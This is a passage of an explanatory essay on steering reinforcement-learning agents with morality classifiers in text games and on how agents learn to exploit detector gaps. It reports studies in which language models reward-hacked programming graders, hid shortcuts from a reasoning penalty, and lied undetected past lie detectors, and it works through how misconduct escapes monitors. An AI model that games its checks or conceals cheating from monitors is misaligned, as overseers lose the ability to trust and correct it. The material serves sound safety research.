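Al Nahian and colleagues built three small games in 2021 and guided their agents with the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier, without training it further on the games.

In Playground World, the agent is on a sports team and has to put on its gear, join a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help its teammates or interrupt them, but it doesn't need to do either. In Superhero World, the agent has to find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can beat an informant and shoot the robbers, or do the informant a favour and persuade the robbers to surrender. Both routes stop the robbery, but the violent one is shorter. In Clerk World, the agent earns reward for stamping forms in a post office. Each time it helps a customer or a coworker, one of the forms stops earning reward.

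These agents used actor-critic learning rather than Q-learning. An actor-critic agent adjusts its choice probabilities directly, whereas a Q-learning agent learns only the values of actions and derives its choices from them. If the critic estimates a total reward of 5 from the current situation and the action taken turns out to be worth 8, the actor makes that action more likely next time. If the action is worth only 2, the actor makes it less likely. The critic learns from the action the agent takes next, as Sarsa does, so its estimates reflect any reranking.

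In Playground World and Superhero World, every version of the agent, including the one with no guidance, learned to earn the full reward. The unguided superhero tended to take the violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix, the two versions that use the classifier to change the reward, almost always took the peaceful one. The reranked version, GG-shaped, chose peaceful actions more than half the time, but not consistently.

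This order was reversed in Clerk World. GG-pos and GG-mix almost never helped anyone, because their formulas multiply the task reward, which is zero for helping. GG-shaped helped much more often, but scored only about 40% as much as the best agent.

Stamping forms is not misconduct, so all the reward GG-shaped lost in Clerk World was legitimate. The agent gave up some of it to help. However, its score also fell late in training without any increase in helping, so part of the loss seems to have had no benefit.

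The measure of good behaviour in these worlds is also rough. Al Nahian and colleagues counted an action as normative if it was neither on the shortest route to the goal nor a cause of failure. Taken literally, this definition includes waiting and looking around. In Playground World, GG-pos and GG-shaped took "normative" actions about 40% of the time, but they were not necessarily helpful that often.

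### Why wording confused the reranked superhero

The classifier performed poorly on these games. On average, it rated shooting the robbers slightly more favourably than persuading them to surrender, and it rated walking south worse than either. It rated helping teammates and annoying them almost the same.

At every step, the program picked one of an action's three descriptions at random, so the same action could get a good score at one step and a bad one at the next. GG-shaped acted on each score immediately, so a misleading description could change its choice. The reward-based agents learned from thousands of episodes, in which the good and bad scores for an action would largely average out.

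Another experiment supports this explanation. Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix in Superhero World with only one description per action, using each of the three sets of descriptions in turn. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the other, it mixed peaceful and violent actions because the classifier misjudged some descriptions and the agent had no others to average them with. The reward-based agents thus coped better with random classifier errors but were just as vulnerable to consistent ones.

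### Twenty-five adventure games

Hendrycks and colleagues tested both methods on a much larger scale the same year. Their environment, Jiminy Cricket, consists of 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and labelling the events that mattered morally. Killing a person has a severity of 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. The immorality score is the total severity of everything the agent does to harm others in an episode.

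The basic agent used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to propose commands and chose among them using Q-learning with Boltzmann selection. It trained for 15,000 steps, with at most 100 actions per episode. To show it more of each game, the researchers started it at five different points along an expert's solution, for a total of 125 experiments per method.

| Version | Immorality | Share of remaining points earned |
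|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposed commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| No guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty of 0.5 in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reranking with a threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reranking with the raw score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Penalty, using the games' own labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Reranking, using the games' own labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

Reranking reduced immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90. The paper's text gives 64%, roughly the result of dividing the reduction by 1.90 instead of 3.13. The same error seems to affect another comparison in the paper, where a fall from 0.054 to 0.040 is given as 34% instead of 26%. The text also lists 23 games in which reranking reduced immorality, but the table shows 22.

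Two games account for about half of the total reduction. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. Without them, the average reduction is about 26%. In *Starcross*, reranking restrained an agent that was making no progress, since neither the guided nor the unguided agent earned any net points.

The penalty did slightly worse than reranking on average and in 18 of the 25 games. The methods were not equally strong, though, because the penalty subtracted 0.5 from the reward, while reranking subtracted 10 from the Q-value, which usually amounts to a ban. The researchers did not report results for a larger penalty. An agent with a penalty also has to learn from experience which of an enormous number of commands are bad, and it has only 15,000 steps to do so. Reranking avoids a flagged command the first time GPT-2 proposes it, and it kept the rate of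 immoral actions lower throughout training.

### A weak test of preserved performance

The guided agents lost almost no points, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that reranking does not sacrifice performance. But the unguided agent earned less than 4% of the available points, so the guided agents had few points to lose.

The trained agent's misconduct was also mostly aimless. An agent that chose at random among the proposed commands had an immorality score of 2.75, not far below the trained agent's 3.13. Training therefore added little misconduct, and filtering out the aimless kind should not lose the agent many points. The agents earned most of their points early in each episode but kept misbehaving at a nearly constant rate until it ended.

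A more capable player would face harder choices, because some harm is difficult to avoid on the way to a full score. The expert's solutions contain few unnecessary immoral acts, yet their average immorality score is still 14.12. Hendrycks and colleagues did not work out how many points a player could earn without any violations, which is the legitimate baseline for judging a guided agent's score.

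Although the average stayed steady, the agent's completion rate changed greatly in some games. With reranking, it doubled in *Enchanter*, from 1.79% to 3.57%, but fell from 4.40% to 2.30% in *Sherlock*. At least some of this is probably chance. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reranked agent completed only 1.72% of *Enchanter* when it was run again with five random seeds.

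The average result replicated better. In the new runs, which replaced one of the games and did not account for severity, reranking cut harmful behaviour by 37%, and completion was 3.39%, compared with 3.48% without guidance.

### How reliable the games' labels are

With the games' own labels, reranking nearly eliminated immoral behaviour. These labels are perfect only in that they also determine the score. When two of the original annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the severity 95% of the time. Both used the same detailed guidelines, under which an act such as breaking into a house is bad whatever the circumstances.

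People who saw the acts in context agreed with the labels much less. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed trained crowd workers 210 labelled moments from the games, each with the 15 turns before it. The workers considered 81% of the moments morally significant. They agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including the victim and the severity, only 24% of the time. They disagreed with one another about whether an act was good or bad in about one in six comparisons.

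A fall from 3.13 to 0.13 therefore means the agent nearly stopped doing what the annotators had marked. Other people might disagree with the annotators about some of the actions it still took and some of those it stopped taking.

### Teaching the agent not to think of it

Ammanabrolu and colleagues also introduced a method that changes the list of commands from which the agent chooses, rather than the reward or the choice of action. Their agent, GALAD, has a small language model that learns from records of other text games to propose commands. During this training, Delphi, a much larger model trained on 1.7 million human moral judgements, estimates the probability that each recorded command is bad. The program multiplies the command's training weight by one minus that probability. If Delphi gives a command a probability of 0.9, the small model learns from it only a tenth as much, and so becomes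 less likely to propose similar commands.

Delphi runs only before the agent starts to play. It has 11 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the small model, so running it at every step would have taken too much computation. The researchers then used a smaller version of Delphi to add reranking or a penalty to GALAD.

| Version | Harmful behaviour | Share of remaining points earned |
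|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' reranking | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same, with more data for proposing commands | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD with reranking | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD with a penalty | 1.53 | 2.45% |
| GALAD with reranking by the games' own labels | 0.45 | 3.52% |

GALAD had the highest completion rate, and it behaved less harmfully than any other version without access to the games' labels. It reduced harm by 15% compared with the older reranking. The paper gives the reduction in harm as 25%, but that figure measures harm per percentage point of completion.

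Adding a penalty made GALAD worse on both measures and reduced its points by a third. The penalty was proportional to the classifier's score, with no threshold, so it also punished actions that the classifier rated only slightly doubtful. Hendrycks and colleagues' reranked agent had also earned fewer points with raw scores. Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute GALAD's decline to the difficulty of pursuing two goals at once and the noise this adds to training.

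The data used to train the agent to propose commands affected its harmful behaviour about as much as the classifier did. When the researchers trained the older agent on more examples of play, its harmful behaviour rose from 1.48 to 2.16, even though the same classifier still reranked its choices. A filter with a fixed error rate lets more misconduct through if the agent considers more bad options.

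A version of GALAD trained with the judgements reversed, so that it learned to propose bad commands, earned 3.49% of the points, slightly less than the normal version. This is further evidence that misconduct gave agents at this level no advantage.

### Looking further ahead

In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) criticise fixed Q-value penalties for ignoring that a harmless-looking command can do damage later and that a slightly bad one can prevent something worse. They trained agents with a separate network that forecasts future immorality, much like Neufeld's violation forecast. The penalty's weight rises while the forecast exceeds a limit.

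Their agents learned from the games' own labels, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when a classifier makes mistakes. An example from *Zork I* suggests that these mistakes could be serious. The agent is up a tree, holding a bird's nest that contains a jewelled egg, and drops the nest. The game's labels mark this as mildly harmful to others. Hendrycks and colleagues' classifier would have received only the words "I drop nest", which mention neither the tree nor the egg.

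Li and colleagues compared agents with and without the forecast in three games, with three runs for each. The forecast reduced immoral behaviour in all three games. This did not affect the score in *Suspect*, but in *Zork I* and *Witness* the unrestrained agent could earn more points. Although the average score over 25 games was nearly unchanged, these small losses suggest that good behaviour lowers the score in particular games.

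The method was also easier to tune. When the researchers changed the starting weight from 10 to 5, their agent's immorality changed less than that of an agent with a fixed Q-value penalty. They then let the program adjust how quickly the weight changes, which helped in only some games.

### Several kinds of wrong

A single score cannot distinguish cruelty from disobedience, so a designer cannot ask an agent to avoid one more strictly than the other. Sagar, in *Patronus*, replaced it with five pairs from moral foundations theory, an account of moral intuitions in psychology: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. The program gives each pair a weight and reduces an action's Q-value by

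10 × Σᵢ wᵢ × (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

where each vice or virtue is 1 if the action involves it and 0 otherwise. With equal weights of 0.2, one vice lowers the Q-value by 2 and one virtue raises it by 2.

The language model Qwen3-14B assigned the vices and virtues to events that the games' annotators had already marked. Sagar checked 150 of its judgements, agreed completely with 71% of them and considered 19% entirely wrong.

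In five of the Jiminy Cricket games, the agent with equal weights earned 6.29% of the points, compared with 6.55% without guidance and 5.00% with Hendrycks and colleagues' reranking. It committed about a third as many vices per percentage point of completion as either of the others. But the comparison favours this agent because it was guided by the same labels used to grade it, while the reranking method relied on a classifier that had no access to them.

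Sagar also gave agents moral weights taken from surveys of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The liberal agent, which had the highest weight on care, did the least harm (0.79) and the conservative agent did the most (0.88), but the difference was small. Cheating was unrelated to the weights. About 64% of the labels concerned harm and less than 1% concerned loyalty, so these games are a poor test of whether an agent follows a complete moral profile.

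Human feedback can also adapt an agent to particular values. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024) used a small amount of real and simulated feedback and report better task performance and less immoral behaviour in a variety of games. In *Stay Moral and Explore*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) report similar gains from an earlier method. According to Li and colleagues, the agent in that earlier method first learns the task by Q-learning, then learns a separate moral policy that changes which commands it considers.

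### Guidance during training and after it

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 134 games in which the player picks from a list of choices. Agents can make enough progress in these games that behaving well means giving up substantial reward. In 2025, Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents on ten of the games, chosen to cover many kinds of violation.

Their unguided agent was a deep Q-learner that trained for 50,000 steps on each game. A second agent trained with a classifier that reranked its choices by lowering the Q-values of harmful ones, without adding a penalty to the reward. The researchers also mixed the trained unguided agent's choice probabilities with those of their own classifiers. In this table, points are a percentage of those available, and violations are scaled so that random play scores 100.

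| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| No guidance | 29.67 | 162 |
| Reranking during training | 27.65 | 105.7 |
| Mixing after training, weight 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 |
| Mixing after training, weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Mixing after training, weight 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |

Guidance during training sacrificed far fewer points than mixing. The unguided agent earned 17.7 points more than random play, and the agent that trained with guidance kept 89% of this advantage. Mixing with a weight of 0.2 produced almost the same number of violations but kept only 41%. Mixing at full weight earned no more points than random play. Adding mixing with a weight of 0.2 to the agent that had trained with guidance reduced its points from 27.65 to 18.3, but reduced violations only from 105.7 to 104.0.

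The violation column somewhat understates the benefit of mixing, because each of those agents avoided only one type of behaviour and the table gives the average of their total violations. On the violation it was meant to avoid, an agent averaged about 90 at half weight and about 70 at full weight, compared with about 110 for the agent guided during training. Mixing is therefore useful to a designer who cares mainly about one kind of misconduct and can accept a large loss of points. However, avoiding one kind can encourage another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offered deception as the alternative to violence.

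### Disruption that looks like better behaviour

Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the classifiers to encourage violations. At a weight of 0.2, the resulting agents earned 19.3 points and had a violation score of 107.8, compared with 19.2 points and 106.0 for the agents steered towards good behaviour. The direction of the guidance hardly mattered, so most of the fall in the violation score from 162 must have had another cause.

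The figures for deception show the same effect. The unguided agent scored 142.

| Mixing weight | Steered away from deception | Steered towards deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92 | 111 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 128 |
| 0.6 | 78 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 71 | 159 |

Even agents steered towards deception deceived less than the unguided agent until the weight reached 0.8. The gap between the columns, which shows the classifier's contribution, is small at low weights and large at high ones.

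The mixing formula probably explains this. If none of the choices in a scene involves deception, the classifier gives them all similar scores, and its probabilities are close to uniform. With a weight of 0.2, about a fifth of the agent's choices in such scenes are nearly random. Each random choice can take the agent off the route it has learned and into scenes where its Q-values are poor. It then plays more like the random agent, scoring fewer points and committing fewer violations. A program that instead subtracts a fixed amount from the Q-values of flagged choices affects harmless scenes only when the classifier wrongly flags a choice.

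The number of violations by the unguided agents also varied widely across the ten games, with a standard deviation above 120 for every type of violation, so a few games probably account for much of the difference from random play.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tested Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, without any reinforcement learning. It earned 12.84 points, and a prompt asking it to be good reduced violations from 103.6 to 97.0. A current model would probably play far better, so this is poor evidence about how well instructions work. Li and colleagues report that in Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 could play while following social norms but earned fewer points than a reinforcement-learning agent.

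### Why different methods do best

Neither penalties nor reranking did better in every experiment, partly because the classifier made different kinds of mistakes. In Superhero World, its classification of an action varied from step to step, and learning from rewards averaged out the errors. In Jiminy Cricket, the classifier always gave the same command the same score, so a penalised agent could not average out the errors. Reranking with the classifier scored 1.90 there, against 2.15 for the penalty (lower is better). With the games' own labels, the scores were 0.13 and 1.26, so better labels helped reranking much more. A stronger penalty might have narrowed that gap.

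How much reward the agent gives up by behaving well also matters. If both routes in Superhero World earn 10 at the end and the peaceful one takes two steps longer, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the peaceful route is worth 8.1 when the violent one is worth 10. Removing a fifth of the violent reward is enough to reverse the agent's preference, and even a poor classifier can produce a penalty that large. In Clerk World, the agent had to give up reward to help, and neither reward formula gave it anything in return. A designer could have added a bonus for helping, but nobody tested whether this would have worked better than reranking.

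Most misconduct in Jiminy Cricket earned no reward, so preventing it barely lowered scores. In MACHIAVELLI, Mujtaba and colleagues note that points are often tied to unethical behaviour and that some scenes require a violation to make progress. The agent guided during training still lost only two points, which suggests that other high-scoring routes existed and that it had time to find them. An agent guided only after training has already learned one route and can't learn another when the guidance blocks part of it.

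Byrd's trader resembles the MACHIAVELLI agents more than the Jiminy Cricket ones because spoofing was by far its best source of profit. The small losses in Jiminy Cricket are therefore a poor guide to what a trader would lose. The MACHIAVELLI results support guiding the trader while it can still learn to trade another way.

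## When the agent learns to exploit the detector's mistakes

A detector's accuracy on a fixed test set is an average over behaviour collected before the agent started learning. As the agent learns, it changes which behaviour the detector has to judge. Under Byrd's penalty, the agent tries to maximise r × (1 − Θ), which favours behaviour with a high profit and a low score. Misconduct that the detector misses has both. It may make up only one window in a thousand of the test set, where it hardly affects the accuracy, and still become most of what the agent does.

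### One gap among a hundred variants

Suppose a prohibited strategy has 100 variants, each worth 25 to a trader that could earn 10 honestly. The detector catches each variant with probability 0.98. If its errors are independent, it catches all 100 with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 87%. A trader that finds a missed variant earns 25 every time it uses it, even if the detector catches the other 99.

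Independence means that missing one variant doesn't change the detector's chance of missing another. Real variants resemble one another, so a detector is likely to catch or miss similar ones together. If the 100 variants form ten groups of ten, and the detector catches or misses each group as a whole, independently of the others, the chance that at least one variant escapes falls to 18%. If it catches or misses all 100 together, the chance is 2%, but a miss then lets the agent use any of them. Errors can also be spread more evenly than independence implies. A detector that always missed exactly two of the 100, chosen at random, would have the same 98% catch rate, but the agent would always have two variants it could use. A 98% catch rate is therefore compatible with any chance from 2% to 100% that at least one variant escapes.

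The example also assumes that the detector treats a given variant the same way every time, as a trained classifier does when its input is the same. If it instead missed a random 2% of attempts, each variant would earn only 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 on average, and the trader would learn to sell honestly for 10.

### When exploitation fails

An agent will learn to exploit its detector if the detector fails to flag some prohibited behaviour that earns more reward than honest behaviour, and the agent finds that behaviour while exploring.

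Almost every learned detector has gaps, because its training examples cover only some of the possible misconduct. The exceptions are cases where a program can check for the misconduct with certainty, such as Li and Shi's ban on deleting a database, or where the possible behaviours are few enough for the designer to test them all.

A gap in the detector does no harm if the agent gains nothing by exploiting it. Most misconduct in the Jiminy Cricket games earned no points, so the agents had little to gain from cruelty that the classifier overlooked. Disguising misconduct can also make it unprofitable. A trader that makes its false demand look innocent to a detector may also make it unconvincing to other traders. If the disguise reduces the trader's profit of 25 by more than 15, honest trading earns more, even though the detector still misses the false demand.

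The trader needs time to find a variant that escapes the detector. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, the trader has about a 10% chance of success in 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to succeed in 100,000. Short training can therefore protect a weak detector, but the firm gradually loses this protection if it lets the agent keep learning. A variant is harder to find if it takes several unusual steps, none of which is profitable by itself.

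An ordinary Q-learning agent benefits from any gaps it happens to find in its filter, but it does not search for them because its value estimates do not account for the filter. In the 2017 Atari study, the agent got past its learned filter in one of the three games.

### Language models trained against a detector

Most of the direct evidence comes from language models. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a grading flaw that let it earn full marks without solving them. They penalised the model whenever a detector flagged its answer. The detector was either a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, or a judge, a larger language model that reads the answer. With either detector, most runs still ended with the model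 cheating.

The researchers then simulated detectors by reversing a random share of the true labels, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy protected against misconduct as well as, or better than, real ones that were at least as accurate before training.

The rewards explain why 90% accuracy was enough. The model earned 0.5 for code that ran and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if it was flagged. Cheating therefore earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and drew a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 on average. With these numbers, honesty earns more than cheating once a detector with random errors is more than about 83% accurate. A real detector can be more accurate than that and still fail, because the model learns to produce answers that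 the detector misclassifies.

Testing the judges before training was also a poor way to choose between them. Four judges did about equally well beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. A model trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for one trained against Qwen3 235B. In a separate task of writing short biographies, a probe caught 68% of the invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged as the model learned.

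A penalty can also hide misconduct without reducing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

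Signs of cheating in the solutions themselves also rose by 26%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The run was small and not part of a production model. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

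### When a detector in training produced honesty

Training against a detector sometimes works. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, got both honest and evasive models from the same set-up. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on 5% of them. They labelled the answers to the rest 1 if truthful, −1 if a detected lie and 2 if an undetected lie. Undetected lies scored highest to represent human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they do not notice that it is false.

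If the detector caught a random share t of lies, lying would earn an average reward of 2 − 3t, and honesty would earn a higher reward once t exceeded a third. But when the models learned by trying out their own answers and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, they still lied in over 85% of their answers, almost always undetected.

Any of three changes could prevent this, and one was a more sensitive detector. When the detector caught 95% of lies, 8% of a model's answers were lies, compared with 93% when it caught 57%.

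Another was to keep the model close to the one it started from. The training maximises

R − β × D(π, π₀)

where R is the reward and D, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities π have moved from the original π₀. The designer sets the strength β. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising β brought lying close to zero, whereas at values below 0.05 about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

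The remaining change was to train the model on a fixed set of answers, so that it could not try out its own. Lying then stayed below 25% at realistic detector sensitivities. Researchers call such training "off-policy", a term that could mislead a designer of trading agents. Q-learning is off-policy in a different sense and still learns from its own exploration, so this result is no reason to expect a Q-learning agent to be honest.

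Cundy and Gleave started with models that their developer had already trained to be honest, which may have helped. They also found that a more accurate model of the rewards generally led to more lying at the same detector sensitivity. A more capable learner may therefore need a better detector.

In November 2026, Ustaomeroglu and Qu reported a more encouraging result in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on programming tasks with three known flaws in the grading. Before training, they built a detector from answers written by another language model, and they never updated it. When they used its scores as a reward penalty, cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, even after twice the usual amount of training. The model also solved more new problems honestly than one trained without a detector. After training, the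 detector still recognised nearly all of a set of known cheating answers.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's detector may have had fewer gaps to exploit because its training examples covered all three flaws. In the main test by Wong and colleagues, the detectors were trained on other material or given only a general description of cheating. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu's rules for labeling cheating also covered those three flaws, so a new kind of cheating could have been counted as success.

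The way the penalty entered training also mattered. Putting the detector's score directly into the training objective let each update adjust the model's internals to lower it, and by the end of training the detectors no longer flagged known cheating answers. The reward penalty also targeted the flagged parts of an answer, but the model had to discover by trial and error what would lower the score.

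### A second detector, or several

The simplest check is a second detector that plays no part in training. If the training detector's score falls and the second one's does not, the agent may be exploiting the training detector's mistakes. The second detector can't prevent this by itself, and it can share the first one's weaknesses. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, Wong and colleagues found that the accuracy of three judges kept out of training had also fallen by 30% to 34%.

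A held-out detector also stops being an independent check if the designer keeps training agents until one passes. Suppose the detector has a 10% chance of missing each misbehaving agent, independently of the others. If the designer trains 20 agents and all of them misbehave, the chance that at least one passes is 88%.

For the same reason, using several detectors together during training helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the 100-variant example had a second detector, also with a catch rate of 98%, so that a variant escapes only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one variant escapes falls from 87% to about 4%. If the second detector misses three-quarters of the variants the first one misses, the chance is still 78%.

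Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, trained four networks to imitate a human who blocks a simulated robot's dangerous actions. The networks had different starting weights and received their examples in different sequences, and the program averaged their estimates of danger. Disagreement among such networks can show that a situation is unfamiliar, but they all learned from the same human decisions, so they may agree on a wrong answer. Detectors that use different inputs, such as one for orders and one for the effect on prices, are more likely to make different mistakes.

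Cundy and Gleave found a warning sign that is easier to check. Many of one model's lies scored below the detector's threshold but well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these lies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

### Retraining on the agent's own behaviour

A designer can collect what the agent does during training, label it and retrain the detector. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three runs without a detector, in which the model had learned to cheat. When they repeated those runs with a penalty based on the probe, none ended in cheating.

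The probe also suppressed cheating in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the problems. But during those runs it began to score the trained model lower than the original model for the same answers, and the gap was about as large as with an ordinary probe. The detector was weakening even though cheating had not yet returned, so a firm that tracked only the rate of cheating would have missed the problem.

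Retraining also requires someone to recognise the new misconduct. Wong and colleagues had a program that could identify every case, but nobody has one for spoofing. If the trader finds a variant that neither the detector nor the people labelling its trades recognise, those people will label it "honest" and teach the detector to accept it. Even with perfect labels, each round of retraining corrects only the mistakes that the agent has already found.

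### Limiting the pressure to exploit

Weakening the penalty is a poor way to reduce the agent's incentive to exploit the detector's mistakes. In the programming task, small or infrequent penalties left cheating as common as before. Larger penalties reduced cheating, but when the detector was a probe, they also tended to make it less reliable. With the largest penalty, set in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs broke down, with the model giving only wrong answers.

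Keeping the agent close to a trusted policy, as β does for language models, has a different drawback, because it can also prevent honest improvement. Suppose the trusted policy is a cautious trader that earns 6. A better honest policy earns 10 at a distance of 2 from the cautious one, and an undetected prohibited policy earns 25 at a distance of 3. The better honest policy beats the cautious one only if 10 − 2β > 6, so β must be below 2. It beats the prohibited one only if 10 − 2β > 25 − 3β, so β must be above 15, and no value of β satisfies both conditions.

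Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for a suitable strength in four small grid games, using two measures of distance and two ways of turning Q-values into a policy. In one game, they found none in any of ten runs. In another, they found one in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the method.

A designer can also make honest behavior more rewarding. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, raising the untrained model's solve rate from 20% to 49%, the share of runs without a detector that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. This works only if easier honest work exists. A trading firm cannot make the market easier, but it can start training in simulated conditions where honest trades are profitable.

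### Screening what the agent learns from

A designer can discard a suspicious experience before the agent learns from it, instead of penalising it. This removes the reward for detected misconduct without giving the agent a reason to lower the detector's score. In the programming task, discarding flagged answers kept the probe's readings stable, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe had missed from the beginning. With judges, discarding worked no better than a penalty.

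Opryshko and colleagues developed a method for screening an agent's experiences without a misconduct detector, for use with Q-learning and similar algorithms. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the program makes two temporary copies of the agent and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then compares the copies' behaviour using the original agent's estimates of reward and future value. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

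Suppose the trader has learned only from honest sales and expects 10 from any sale. It then pays 1 to place false bids and sells for 25 on the next step. The copy that learns from this experience places the bids again, which is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 under the original estimates. The other copy sells at once, which is worth 10 under the same estimates. Because 8 is less than 10, the program discards the experience.

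In four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, agents with this screening performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Replacing suspicious rewards with a large punishment worked worse than discarding them. The punished experiences stayed in the agent's memory and discouraged the temporary copies from misbehaving, so the comparison could no longer show where a new experience would lead.

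The method depends on what the agent already values, so it needs early experience without any exploitation. Byrd's restricted trader could supply that experience for spoofing. If the estimates took the sale price into account, they would be high for a high price however the trader had obtained it, and the program would accept the spoofing. If they ignored the sale price, the program would discard the spoofing, but it would also discard a new honest technique with the same cost of 1 and sale price of 25, because both would score 8. Screening also made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.
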